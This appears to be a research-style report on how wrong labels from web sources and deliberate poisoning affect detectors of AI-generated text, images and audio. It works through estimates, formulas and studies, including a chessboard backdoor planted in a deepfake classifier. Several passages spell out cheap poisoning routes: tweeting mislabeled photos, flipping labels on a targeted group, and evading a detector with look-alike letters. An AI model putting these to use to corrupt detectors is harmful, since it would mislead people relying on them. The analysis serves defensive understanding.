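Researchers can also label a picture as real based on the account that uses it. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) treated 10,000 profile pictures from the most-followed Twitter accounts in their data as real, because they reasoned that very popular users are unlikely to use a fake face. To plant a synthetic face there, an attacker would need an account with a huge following.

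### How many joke posts would get through?

The TWIGMA figures allow a rough estimate for a new dataset built with the same method, since the TWIGMA collection ends two years before the TikTok jokes about Veo.

Chen and Zou's search returned about 2.2 million tweets, of which about 1.3 million had a photo they could download. Removing duplicates left 623,707 tweets, about 28% of the original total, with 805,650 images. Neither filter depends on whether a picture is synthetic.

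Suppose that one tweet in 200, or 11,000 in total, was a joke that put an AI hashtag on a real photo. If these tweets survived at the same rate as the others, about 3,100 of them, with 4,000 images, would end up in the dataset, making up 0.5% of it. But these jokes always include a photo, while 41% of all the tweets had none to download. Allowing for that raises the estimate to about 6,800 images, or 0.8%. The number would be lower if many jokers shared the same famous picture, because removing duplicates leaves only one copy. These estimates scale with the assumed rate of one in 200.

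Someone who wanted to corrupt the dataset could do so far more efficiently than the jokers. A tweet can hold four photos, and if they were all different, all four would stay in the dataset. The table compares how many tweets it would take for mislabeled images to make up a given share of the dataset, assuming they are added to the existing images and those are all correctly labeled.

| Wrong share of the dataset | Joke tweets that survive at the average rate | Deliberate tweets with four new photos each |
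|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22,200 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 115,800 | 10,600 |
| 10% | 244,400 | 22,400 |

One patient person with a photo archive could post two thousand tweets. Limiting the number of images per account would be an easy defense, since the attacker would then need many accounts as well as many photos.

### Labels from another detector

A developer with many unlabeled items can have an existing detector label them. As with the essays, the rarer synthetic items are, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) identified AI-generated images in five Reddit communities with a classifier that had been right on 91% of 109 test images. If one in 20 of the Reddit images were synthetic and the classifier erred equally often on real and synthetic images, it would correctly flag about 45 of every 1,000 images and wrongly flag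 about 85. Nearly two thirds of the "synthetic" labels would be wrong, even though 91% of all labels would be right.

Ricker and colleagues did much better by looking only for faces from a single website that shows visitors a new artificial portrait each time the page loads. Their detector flagged 7,723 of nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures, and they estimated from manual checks that 1.4% of the flagged pictures, or about 110, were real. They also estimated that the detector missed around 3% of fakes. That estimate covers only the kind of face the detector was built to find, so the detector could have missed more portraits from other generators.

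An outsider without access to the dataset can still poison its labels here by evading the first detector. For example, a synthetic essay with Cyrillic look-alike letters that gets past that detector would enter the next detector's training data labeled as human writing.

Errors can also spread through more than one step. Skoularikis and colleagues apparently checked S-HArM with the version of RINE that was trained on TWIGMA. If so, Twitter hashtags helped shape the check on labels from Reddit and X. The researchers didn't relabel or remove anything based on RINE's results, so the check didn't affect the dataset, but a developer who dropped the 18% that RINE didn't flag would have passed on RINE's blind spots.

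### User reports and corrections

People often correct labels they disagree with, and those corrections are appealing training data. S-HArM uses some from Community Notes, a program on X in which volunteers attach explanations to misleading posts. Skoularikis and colleagues selected posts whose notes mentioned AI. Even a note such as "this is a real photo, not AI" could qualify a post if the note's author had marked the post as misleading. X shows a note to everyone only after enough contributors rate it helpful, but the researchers' listed selection rules don't require that rating. One volunteer's unconfirmed note could therefore have been enough to include a post. The 82% flag rate covers these posts along with the others, so the noise in the notes alone is unknown.

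Complaints about a detector's own verdicts are worse labels, and they get worse as the detector improves. In the earlier example, a detector checks 10,000 essays and catches 450 synthetic ones. Suppose every falsely accused student complains, along with one in ten of the guilty ones.

With a false positive rate of 1%, there are 95 honest complaints and 45 dishonest ones, so about a third of the complaints are false. With a rate of 0.01%, there is one honest complaint and the same 45 dishonest ones. If a developer added all the essays to the training set as human writing at that rate, almost all of them would be AI-written essays that the detector currently classifies correctly. A company can still learn from complaints without training on them. For example, it could notice that many come from people who write in English as a second language, and then add older essays by such writers.

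### What commercial makers disclose

Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.1* that Pangram generates all its AI text in-house. Its human text includes essays, reviews, books, news and "general web text", all of which Pangram owns or has under a private or open license. A license doesn't establish who wrote a text, so the protection against mislabeling comes from the text's date. Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025) state that the human datasets come from before 2022, but *Pangram 3.1* doesn't give a cutoff.

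In *Pangram's Commitment to Data Privacy*, Pangram Labs also promises never to train any AI system on data that customers submit, and its *Data Privacy* says that the training set contains no user submissions. The promise isn't tied to a version, so it should cover Pangram 4 as well. If Pangram keeps it, nobody can poison the detector by submitting synthetic essays or filing false complaints. Masrour and colleagues write that the company takes reports of false positives very seriously and works to reduce false positives, but they don't explain how a report leads to a change in the model.

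These are the company's own statements, and outsiders can't inspect the full training set. They can inspect the smaller set that Pangram Labs released for EditLens, its method for spotting AI-edited text. The release includes 60,000 training examples and lists the human sources and the models that wrote the rest. Most of the human sources are collections of news, stories and reviews that researchers published in 2022 or earlier. One, a collection of education-related web pages, dates from 2024, so the reliability of its "human" labels depends on when each page was written, which can't be determined from the collection's date.

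Other makers describe their training data in less detail. Epoch AI describes Originality.ai's only as a large labeled corpus of human and AI writing, which could mean old books and in-house mirrors or text recently scraped from forums.

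## How can a detector learn the right answer from partly wrong labels?

Any developer who takes labels from forums or hashtags will collect some wrong ones, and training doesn't identify which they are. The detector can still be nearly as good as one trained on perfect labels, because it learns from many similar items at once, and the correct labels among them usually outnumber the wrong ones.

A detector can learn the right answer from partly wrong labels if it has plenty of examples of each kind of item and the errors fall at random. Suppose a training set contains 11 human-written restaurant reviews, identical in every feature the detector uses, and each has a 40% chance of carrying the wrong label. Wrong labels will outnumber right ones about 25% of the time. With 101 such reviews this happens about 2% of the time, and with 1,001 practically never. A program that gives each kind of item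 its most common label would then be right about almost every kind, even though 40% of the labels are wrong. For web labels, however, it is doubtful that the errors are random.

### What wrong labels do to the score

Most detectors output a score instead of counting votes. Let p be the chance that an item is synthetic, given everything the detector can see in it. Let a be the share of real items that carry the label "synthetic" (real-as-AI), and b the share of synthetic items that carry the label "real" (AI-as-real). Assume for now that a and b are the same for every item. An item can then get the label "synthetic" in two ways:

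- It is synthetic and its label is right, which has probability p(1 − b).
- It is real and its label is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)a.

Adding the two gives the chance q that the item carries the label "synthetic":

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, use the same formula to test datasets for labeling errors.

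A detector trained on these labels learns q, although its maker wants p. If a share q of similar items carry the label 1 ("synthetic") and the model gives all of them the score s, the average cross-entropy loss is −[q log s + (1 − q) log(1 − s)], which is smallest when s = q. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, the score approaches the share of such items labeled "synthetic", whether or not those labels are true.

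If a + b is below 1, q rises in a straight line as p rises. Items keep their order, but their scores run from a to 1 − b instead of from 0 to 1. If a + b equals 1, every item gets the same score and the labels carry no information. If a + b is above 1, the order reverses.

The rates a and b differ from the error figures that dataset builders usually report. For example, about 8% of the images labeled "synthetic" in the collection built from fact-checks were mislabeled. That figure is a share of the images labeled synthetic, whereas a is a share of the real images. If a developer combined 1,000 images labeled synthetic from that collection with 1,000 correctly labeled photographs, the dataset would hold 1,080 real images, 80 of them mislabeled. So a would be 7.4%, and b would be zero.

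### Where the decision line falls

When the two error rates are equal, with a = b = r, the formula becomes q = r + (1 − 2r)p. An item with p = 0.5 then has q = 0.5, and if r is below 0.5, every other item's q is on the same side of 0.5 as its p. A detector that flags items scoring over 50% would therefore flag the same items as one trained on perfect labels.

Unequal rates move the line. Setting q to 0.5 and solving for p gives

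p = (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.02, this is 0.40/0.88, or about 0.455. The detector therefore flags some items that are slightly more likely to be real than synthetic. This matters little if few items are that close to the middle of the scale. The change at the top matters more.

| True chance that the item is synthetic (p) | Score if a = b = 10% | Score if a = 10%, b = 2% |
|---|---|---|
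| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.455 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In the last column no score can exceed 0.98, so a detector with a threshold of 0.99 would flag nothing, not even text that is certainly machine-written. The same problem arises when labels are wrong at an equal rate r in both directions. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that 50% is then the only threshold that doesn't change. Any other threshold t has to move to t + r(1 − 2t). If 1% of the labels were wrong in each direction, a developer who wants to flag items with p above 0.99 would need a threshold of about 0.98.

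Moving the threshold is enough to repair this, because the order of the items is intact. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes the same point about telling gamma rays from other cosmic particles. The scoring function can be learned directly from the noisy labels, and only the threshold has to be adjusted for the clean ones. Many detector makers already do this when they flag texts that score above nearly all of a set of human texts. That rule uses only the rank of each score, so it still works if wrong labels have compressed the scores into a narrower range.

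In practice, squeezing the scores into a narrower range probably still hurts detection at very low false positive rates. Suppose one item has a 1% chance of being human-written and another has a 0.01% chance. With clean labels they'd score 0.99 and 0.9999, and the cross-entropy loss would treat the difference as large because the odds differ by a factor of about 100. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.02 they'd score 0.971 and 0.980, and the odds would differ by less than half. Training then does much less to separate the two items, and ordinary estimation error can hide the remaining difference. This affects detector makers who aim for one false alarm in 10,000 documents, because they need to separate items in this range.

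Poyiadzi and colleagues use the shift in the middle of the scale to test whether the two error rates differ. An item that is equally likely to be in either class should score 0.5 if the rates are equal, and 0.54 with the unequal rates above. A developer who knows some such items can check whether their scores differ from 0.5 by more than chance would produce. The researchers admit that these items may be hard to find. For AI detection it would be very hard, since someone would have to know that a text contains no clue either way.

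The reassuring result for equal error rates assumes a model flexible enough to give every kind of item its own score. Menon and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that if a model can only add up weighted features, even random errors at equal rates can reduce it to guessing on some datasets. The proof covers a family of common loss functions and uses specially constructed data. It justifies some caution about small detectors built on a few features, but it is little evidence about large neural networks.

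### The cost in data

Random errors also make learning slower. Suppose that a share r of the labels is wrong in each direction, and that a classifier is wrong about a share e of items. It disagrees with an item's label when the label is right and the classifier is wrong, or when the label is wrong and the classifier is right:

disagreement = (1 − r)e + r(1 − e) = r + (1 − 2r)e

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that, on average, the best classifier on the noisy labels is therefore also the best on the true ones. This result goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988).

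If two detectors have true error rates of 2% and 5%, and a quarter of the labels are wrong, the detectors will disagree with the labels 26% and 27.5% of the time. The better detector still has the lower rate, but the gap has shrunk from 3 percentage points to 1.5. The random error in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of items, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many items. In general, wrong labels multiply the useful size of a dataset by about (1 − 2r)², where r is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

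| Wrong labels in each direction | Data needed, compared with clean labels | What a million labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times | 960,000 |
| 5% | 1.2 times | 810,000 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 640,000 |
| 25% | 4 times | 250,000 |
| 37.5% | 16 times | 62,500 |
| 45% | 100 times | 10,000 |

Dataset builders usually report that a few percent of labels are wrong, and a developer could make up for that by collecting a little more data. As the error rate approaches 50%, the amount of extra data needed grows very rapidly.

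These figures are a rule of thumb. They come from theorems that state how much data is sufficient, which can be far more than a developer needs. Diochnos gives one for a learner that picks the best of H candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect. To get an error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2r)²)

examples. For a million candidates, an error rate below 1% and 95% confidence, that comes to about 350,000 examples with clean labels and 1.4 million if a quarter are wrong. Later work, Diochnos notes, replaced ε² with ε, which lowers the requirement a great deal. The factor for noise is more stable. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) has it in a formula of the improved kind, and *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) has it in a formula for majority votes. The latter paper also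 warns that its bounds are loose and that the sample needed in practice is not high. How much noise a real detector withstands is a matter for experiment.

### Wrong labels among the texts that set the threshold

All of this assumes a clean set of human texts for setting the threshold. If that set contains synthetic texts, the resulting error doesn't average out, so a larger set doesn't help.

Let c be the share of the "human" set that is really synthetic, and t the target false positive rate. The maker puts the threshold where a share t of the whole set scores above it. Some of the flagged texts are human and some are synthetic, so

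c × (true positive rate) + (1 − c) × (false positive rate) = t

The second term can't be negative, so the true positive rate can't exceed t/c, however good the detector is. With c = 1% and t = 0.1%, the detector catches at most 10% of synthetic texts. A perfect detector reaches this limit because the mislabeled texts fill all the places above the threshold. An imperfect detector catches fewer.

| Synthetic share of the "human" set | Target of 1% | Target of 0.1% | Target of 0.01% |
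|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 0.1% | no limit | no limit | 10% |
| 1% | no limit | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |

The limit matters only when c is larger than t. A detector maker who aims for a false positive rate of 0.01% therefore needs a human set with fewer than one synthetic text in 10,000, which is much stricter than any requirement in the previous calculations. Judging by the control check with Pangram, web pages from before the spread of chatbots seem to come close to meeting this requirement. A set of recent web pages with human bylines would almost certainly not meet it.

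In a small set, the result varies by chance. The example of ten mislabeled texts among 3,000 has t/c = 30%, but the detector caught about 36% on average, because the threshold is the score of one text and not an exact percentile. The limit also assumes that the mislabeled texts resemble the synthetic texts the detector will meet later. If they came from an old chatbot with an obvious style, they would get the highest scores and raise the threshold further, so newer models' texts would escape detection more often than the table suggests. If they scored like human writing, they would barely change the threshold.

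This kind of contamination pushes the actual false positive rate below its target, so the detector misses more cheaters without falsely accusing more people. A maker who checks only for false accusations would not notice the problem.

### Why neural networks learn the pattern first

The noise formula describes what a detector learns about kinds of items. A large neural network can also memorize individual items, including any wrong labels, usually later in training.

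A detector might train on 100 similar human-written essays, ten of them mislabeled "synthetic", and give them all the same score. Under cross-entropy loss, each essay pushes that score toward its label (0 for human, 1 for synthetic) with a strength equal to the gap between them. The score starts at 0.5, so all the essays push equally hard, and it falls because 90 push down and only ten push up. As it falls, the downward pushes weaken and the upward pushes strengthen. They balance at 0.1, where 90 pushes of 0.1 equal ten pushes of 0.9. This is the score the formula gives for a = 0.10.

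The network can now lower its loss further only by memorizing the ten essays, which means using something peculiar to each one, such as a typo or an unusual name, to treat it differently from the 90. Memorization starts slowly because all the essays push on the pattern they share, while a typo in one essay gets a push from that essay alone. At the start, the net push on the shared pattern is 80 times as strong (80 surplus downward pushes against one).

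Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, prove a version of this for a small network. In their model, every item has a signal that depends on its true class and a random pattern unrelated to the class. By the end of the first stage of training, the network gives every training item its true class, including the mislabeled ones. In the second stage, the correctly labeled items have little loss left, so the mislabeled ones dominate the updates, and the network learns the wrong label for a fixed share of them. Its error rate on new items is then at least half the smaller of the two flip rates, or at least 1% if the rates are 10% and 2%.

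The harm in the second stage depends on the assumption that new items share misleading features with the training items. Han and colleagues build the new items partly from the training items' random patterns, which stand in for misleading features that recur in real data. Memorizing a typo that never appears again doesn't affect how a network classifies later essays, but a network that has memorized a mislabeled drawing through the artist's signature may well flag the artist's other drawings.

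In measurements, small networks also learned the correct labels before memorizing the wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a simple network on images of handwritten digits after changing 20% of the labels. After five passes through the data, the network still gave about 96% of the mislabeled digits their true class. Memorization began around the tenth to twelfth pass, and by the 200th the network reproduced 96–98% of the wrong labels. The test was easier than a detector's task in one way, because a wrong label could be any of nine other digits, whereas the wrong labels in a detector's training data all give the same wrong answer.

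Networks don't always learn the correct labels before the wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones from the beginning, and that a network reading handwritten digits did something similar. The paper's explanation is that a mislabeled item can contribute more to an update than a correctly labeled one. Both results come from full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole dataset. Large models normally train on small batches, so commercial detectors may not behave this way, but the results are a reason for caution about relying on correct labels being learned first.

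### When the chance of an error depends on the item

So far we have assumed that a and b are the same for every item, but on the web they vary. A smooth photograph is more often falsely accused of being AI-generated than a grainy one, and a real clip of a band on stage is more likely to carry a joking Veo hashtag than one of a parking lot.

Menon and colleagues show that the noise formula still holds when each item's own error rates replace a and b. However, the scores may no longer keep their order. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the condition for learning as a + b below 1 for every item, because labels that agree with the truth on average may still be useless for some items.

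The Reddit crowd that judges whether pictures are real called 33% of the real posts AI and 20% of the synthetic posts real. If those errors fell at random, a detector trained on the crowd's verdicts would give scores between 0.33 and 0.80, and it would score a picture 0.50 when the true probability that it is AI is p = 0.36. A better threshold would fix that. But if the crowd calls 60% of smooth-looking real photos AI and only 10% of the others, the average is still 33% when a little under half of the real photos are smooth. The detector would then score a smooth photo 0.60 and flag it as AI, even if it is unmistakably real. More data from the same crowd would only bring the score closer to 0.60.

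The ranking can fail well before an error rate reaches one half. A developer might have reliable labels for every essay in the training set, while 10% of the real social media posts carry a false "synthetic" label. A post that is certainly real then scores 0.10, and an essay with a 5% chance of being synthetic scores 0.05. The post ranks higher even though the essay is more likely to be synthetic, so no single threshold can flag the essay without also flagging the post. This situation should be common, since many developers mix their own labels with labels from the web.

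Some item-dependent errors are harmless. Menon and colleagues prove that the 50% line stays in place if, for each item, a wrong label is equally likely in both directions and the chance is below one half. They also prove that certain errors that are most frequent for borderline items, such as when annotators struggle with hard cases, don't change the ranking. Neither result helps much here, because the false labels from jokes and photo-editing metadata go in only one direction, and an item that is hard for people may be easy for a detector. A real photograph with an odd composition can fool most viewers while the camera's noise pattern leaves hardly any doubt that it is real, so the errors cluster on items whose p is close to zero, not on the borderline.

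The cause of label errors can matter as much as their number. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) used a group of classifiers to label images that had been deliberately blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded. The errors depended on how the images were damaged. For instance, as a photograph of a dog lost contrast, the fur and snout faded until the outline looked like a black cat. Two well-known training methods for noisy labels failed on some of these datasets, although they coped with similar amounts of noise from unreliable labelers.

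The best evidence on real web errors is more encouraging, though it doesn't apply directly to detectors. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had workers check 212,588 images from Google image search, then replaced between 0 and 80% of two clean training sets with images that the search had mislabeled. For comparison, they also changed the same shares of labels at random. Networks trained from scratch did better with the web errors. Their best accuracy, averaged over the ten noise levels, was 64.9% with web errors and 58.3% with random errors on everyday objects, and 77.7% and 53.8% on car models. On everyday objects, the advantage disappeared for networks that had already trained on a large clean dataset.

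Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors do less harm because the wrong images resemble the right ones. A search for one car model may return a similar car, and a network trained on it still learns something about cars. Detectors can't count on this because they have only two classes. A real photograph labeled "synthetic" is evidence for the opposite of the truth, and it should do more harm the more it resembles other real photographs. The experiment also gives less reason to rely on networks learning patterns before they memorize errors. With random errors, accuracy peaked and then dropped a lot as the networks memorized the wrong labels. With web errors it dropped much less, and on the cars hardly at all, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn patterns first on such data and that stopping training early may help less.

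The harm from deliberate mislabeling depends mostly on whether the attacker can choose which items to mislabel. Diochnos describes an attacker who gets a chance to change each label with probability r, where r is below one half, and can decline to use it. This attacker does no more harm than random noise at rate r, because any label the attacker leaves alone stays correct.

An attacker who can choose which items to mislabel needs far fewer false labels than one who mislabels at random. Diochnos uses a learner that sorts items into groups and gives each group its most common label. The attacker can make it wrong about a group by flipping slightly more than half of that group's labels, so causing an error rate of ε takes false labels on only a little more than ε/2 of the data. Suppose a training set has a million pictures, half of them real, and 20,000 of the real ones are pencil portraits.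 If the detector judges the portraits as one group, 10,001 false labels, about 1% of the dataset, are enough to make it flag every pencil portrait, which raises its false positive rate on real pictures to 4%. If the same number of false labels were spread at random among the real pictures, only about 2% of the portraits would be mislabeled, and the detector would still classify the group as real.

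An attacker who can replace items as well as labels doesn't have to choose which examples to tamper with. A theorem by Kearns and Li, which Diochnos also presents, considers two possible rules that agree about everything except one kind of item. If that kind makes up 1% of the data, an attacker who controls a random 0.99% of the training set can add as many falsely labeled examples of it as there are honest ones. This takes nearly twice as many changes as flipping labels in such a group, but the data then looks the same whichever rule is true, so no training method can do better than guess which rule that is. The theorem assumes that the attacker could have tampered with any example, so it doesn't apply to a developer who also has some trusted pictures of that kind, such as pencil portraits scanned from old books.

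## How many randomly wrong labels does it take to break a detector?

If the wrong labels fall at random, a detector with plenty of training data should keep working until almost half of its labels are wrong. Cao and Gong (2021) tested this prediction most directly, in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*. They trained a classifier on about 933,000 faces to detect those that software had altered or replaced, and flipped a growing share of the training labels. The classifier broke down completely only when half of the labels were wrong.

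### Flipped labels in a face classifier

The faces came from two public video collections. FaceForensics++ has 1,000 real YouTube videos and 4,000 altered copies, made with four face-editing methods. The other, from a competition that Facebook ran, has videos of 3,426 paid actors and fakes made with eight methods. Cao and Gong cut the faces out of individual frames and combined a sample of both collections into a training set of 472,000 real and 461,000 fake faces.

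Their classifier was Xception, a neural network already trained to sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories. They gave it a new last layer with two outputs, trained that layer alone for three passes through the data, and then trained the whole network for 15 more. After each pass they measured its accuracy on a separate validation set, and they kept the most accurate version. With correct labels, this version classified 96% of the test faces correctly.

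The attack swapped the "real" and "fake" labels on randomly chosen training faces and then retrained the detector. The test faces were left unchanged.

| Labels flipped | Wrong labels in training | Accuracy on test faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96% |
| About 25% | About 233,000 | About 92% |
| 37.5% | About 350,000 | About 89% |
| 50% | About 467,000 | About 50% (every face called real) |

The seven-point loss means that errors rose from 4 to 11 per 100 faces, which is still mild for a training set with more than a third of its labels wrong. Cao and Gong suspect that the classifier lost so little accuracy because the training set is so redundant, and that it can learn as long as correctly labeled faces clearly outnumber the flipped ones. The sample-size rule from the previous section is consistent with this explanation, since it implies that 933,000 labels with 37.5% wrong are as useful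 as about 58,000 clean ones.

When 50% of the labels are flipped at random, the classifier can't learn anything from them. Cao and Gong think it classified every face as real because the training set had more real faces than fake ones, but this can't be the whole reason, since flipping half the labels in each class leaves almost exactly as many faces labeled real as labeled fake. The validation step may explain it better. If the validation labels were correct, as they seem to have been, a classifier that calls everything real scores 50.6% on that set and one that calls everything fake scores 49.4%, so the procedure would select the first.

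Cao and Gong conclude that an attacker would have to flip more than about 40% of the labels, here over 370,000 faces. Most of the web error rates described earlier are far lower. About 8% of the images labeled synthetic in the fact-check collection were mislabeled, and joke hashtags would probably add less than 1%. Only the Reddit crowd came close, misjudging 33% of real posts and 20% of synthetic ones. Testing would probably reveal flipping on that scale, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the victim would already have paid for the training.

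### A small pattern on 5% of the faces

The second attack in the same study needed far fewer wrong labels. Cao and Gong drew a chessboard in the bottom right corner of a random 5% of the training faces and labeled all of those faces real. The chessboard covered 0.1% of the picture, or roughly nine by nine pixels. After training, the classifier classified every test face with the chessboard as real.

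About half of the chosen faces were already real, so only about 23,000 faces, or 2.5% of the training set, had a wrong label. Yet the attack succeeded completely, whereas 350,000 random flips had lowered accuracy by seven points. When flips are random, most labels on any common kind of face are still right. But every face with a chessboard was labeled "real", so nothing in the data contradicted the link between the chessboard and real faces.

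This test did not include faces without the chessboard, but *Where the Devil Hides* (2025), a later study of backdoors in deepfake detectors, found that accuracy on ordinary faces stayed fairly stable while the attack reached full strength at 5%.

### Why the face test is easier than the web

Neighboring frames of a video are nearly identical, which probably made the random label flips much less harmful. Judging by how Cao and Gong built the training set, more than three quarters of its real faces came from only 720 videos, at around 500 faces per video. Because the flips applied to individual frames, every video kept a large majority of correct labels.

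On the web, a wrong label usually applies to a whole video. Suppose a detector trains on five videos of one kind of scene, with 500 frames each, and each label has a 25% chance of being wrong. Wrong labels will almost never outnumber right ones if the errors affect frames independently, but they will about 10% of the time if the errors affect whole videos. Nearly a million frames therefore protect against mislabeled videos much less than the number suggests.

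The network also had a head start because it had been pretrained on a large set of ordinary photographs. Jiang and colleagues, whose study of image-search errors appeared in the previous section, tested networks with and without pretraining. On photographs of 196 car models with 40% of the labels flipped at random, a pretrained network reached 69% accuracy, while one trained from scratch reached 40%. Among the seven pretrained networks they compared, those that did better on ordinary photographs also tended to do better after training on wrong labels. Many detector makers start from a pretrained network, so this advantage is realistic.

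A developer whose labels all come from the web is less likely to have clean validation faces for choosing the best version of a detector. The choice matters because the pretrained car network fell from 69% at its best to 57% by the end of training, as it memorized the flipped labels. A developer with randomly wrong validation labels could still pick roughly the right moment to stop, since random errors make every version look worse without changing which one looks best. But if the training and validation labels share a one-sided error, such as drawings falsely labeled as AI, validation will favor versions that have learned the error.

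Accuracy is also the wrong measure for many uses. Even with correct labels, the face classifier flagged 5% of real faces as fake, which is 500 times the 0.01% false positive rate that some makers of text detectors aim for. The experiment therefore can't show how flipped labels affect a detector tuned to a rate that low.

Flipped labels would probably do more damage at strict settings because they compress the scores (see the previous section). If a quarter of real faces were labeled fake and a quarter of fake faces were labeled real, a face with a 1% chance of being real and one with a 0.01% chance would get odds that differ by less than 3%, instead of by a factor of 100.

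The fakes were also of an older kind. Two of the four methods in FaceForensics++ use conventional computer graphics, and all four alter a face in a real video, whereas current generators can make the entire video. Each method seems to have left its own easily learned traces. In another of Cao and Gong's tests, a classifier trained on fakes from one method caught almost all new fakes from that method but only 0 to 24% of those from another. If current generators leave fainter traces, fewer wrong labels may be enough to break a detector, but this is an untested guess.

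An attacker can also choose which labels to flip instead of flipping them at random. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack by Paudice and colleagues that looks for the flips that raise a model's loss the most. It multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on breast cancer data, by 4.5 on spam and by 6 on handwritten digits. The attack required full knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm, which someone posting mislabeled pictures on social media won't have.

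### Web errors compared with random flips

In image-recognition tests by Jiang and colleagues, real web labeling errors did less harm on average than random label flips. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison with a detector, but the image results at each noise level show when the difference matters. The table gives the best accuracy a standard network reached on the car photographs.

| Wrong labels | Random flips, from scratch | Web errors, from scratch | Random flips, pretrained | Web errors, pretrained |
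|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 82.4% | 88.3% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| 20% | 69.9% | 84.9% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| 40% | 40.4% | 77.4% | 69.3% | 82.2% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 47.5% | 73.2% |
| 80% | 3.1% | 43.3% | 16.1% | 60.0% |

Random flips did more damage than web errors at every noise level, and the gap was widest for networks trained from scratch. The gap was smaller on everyday objects, but random flips were still worse. With 40% wrong labels, a network trained from scratch lost about 16 points with random flips and 6 with web errors. The pattern also held when the researchers built the noisy sets entirely from web images instead of mixing web errors into an existing collection.

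The exception was a pretrained network classifying pictures of everyday objects. When 15% to 60% of the labels were wrong, its best accuracy was up to two percentage points lower with web errors than with random flips. This was an easy test because the network had been pretrained, with correct labels, on the collection the pictures came from. Even here, random flips did far more harm if training continued to the end. With 60% of the labels wrong, final accuracy was 41% with random flips and 70% with web errors.

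The car results also show how much the size of the training set matters. The set had only 8,144 photographs, about 42 per car model, and flipping 20% of the labels lowered the accuracy of the network without pretraining by more than 20 points. Flipping 25% lowered the face classifier's accuracy by four. A share of wrong labels that hardly affects a detector trained on hundreds of thousands of similar examples may seriously harm one trained on a few dozen examples of each kind. Both can be true of the same detector if, for example, its training data includes a huge number of English essays and very few Welsh poems.

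The milder effect of web errors should reassure a detector maker only a little. Many of those errors were pictures that belonged to none of the categories, such as a fly in the results for "ladybug". A detector has only two classes, so every wrong label in its data is a flip from one class to the other.

Web errors cluster, and that does carry over to detectors. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a Honda Civic, which people confuse with a Honda Accord more often when the photograph shows it from the side. This clustering didn't make web errors worse than random ones overall, but a network could easily become bad at side views without much change in its average accuracy over 196 car models. Similarly, a detector can have good overall accuracy and still flag every pencil portrait.

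### Tests on audio and text detectors

Few later studies have tested label flipping on detectors. None seems to have repeated the face experiment, with several noise levels, on a text detector or on images and videos from current generators.

The newest test, on audio, reveals very little because the detector was already less accurate than a coin toss. Jamdar and Belman (2026), in *Pop Goes the Verifier*, attacked a version of VoicePop, which checks whether a voice is live by measuring the small bursts of breath people make on sounds such as "p" and "b". They relabeled 20% of the fake clips as real, and accuracy went from 37.52% to 37.21%. In *SyntheticPop* (2025), an earlier study with the same kind of flip, the system did better before the attack when it could train on all the data, getting 74.4% of real clips and 68.6% of fakes right. The more damaging attack in that study also added a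 low hum to the mislabeled clips. At the same 20% rate, it brought accuracy as low as 14%.

The percentage of flipped labels can also mislead when one class is much larger than the other, as in the audio data. The full training set has 22,800 fake clips and only 2,580 real ones. Relabeling 20% of the fakes would add 4,560 clips to the "real" class, and nearly two thirds of that class would then be fake. The main test avoided this by using equal numbers of fake and real clips, so relabeling 20% of the fakes makes the "real" class only one sixth fake.

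For text, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025) flipped 10% of the training labels at random as one check on a new training method in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*. A single noise level can't show where a detector breaks, and 10% is unlikely to break a detector with plenty of training data.

Wu and colleagues also argue that random flips are a poor model of errors in text labels. Many texts are partly human-written and partly machine-written, so either label is somewhat wrong. To imitate this, they replaced a quarter of each machine-written text with human writing and kept the label "machine". A detector then did better when they softened the labels slightly, so that training no longer pushed it toward complete certainty. Experiments that flip clean labels don't include this kind of error, which may be more common than flips as people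 use chatbots to edit their own writing.

A much larger share of wrong labels got into one text dataset by accident. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found that in one test set of DetectRL, a 2024 benchmark for text detectors, 336 of the 1,008 records labeled human contain machine-written text. The matching training set has the same defect in 10,847 of 32,574 records, again one third. They traced the error to how someone had divided the data into sets, since the original records have the right labels. They used the original records, so their study doesn't measure how the wrong labels affect a detector.

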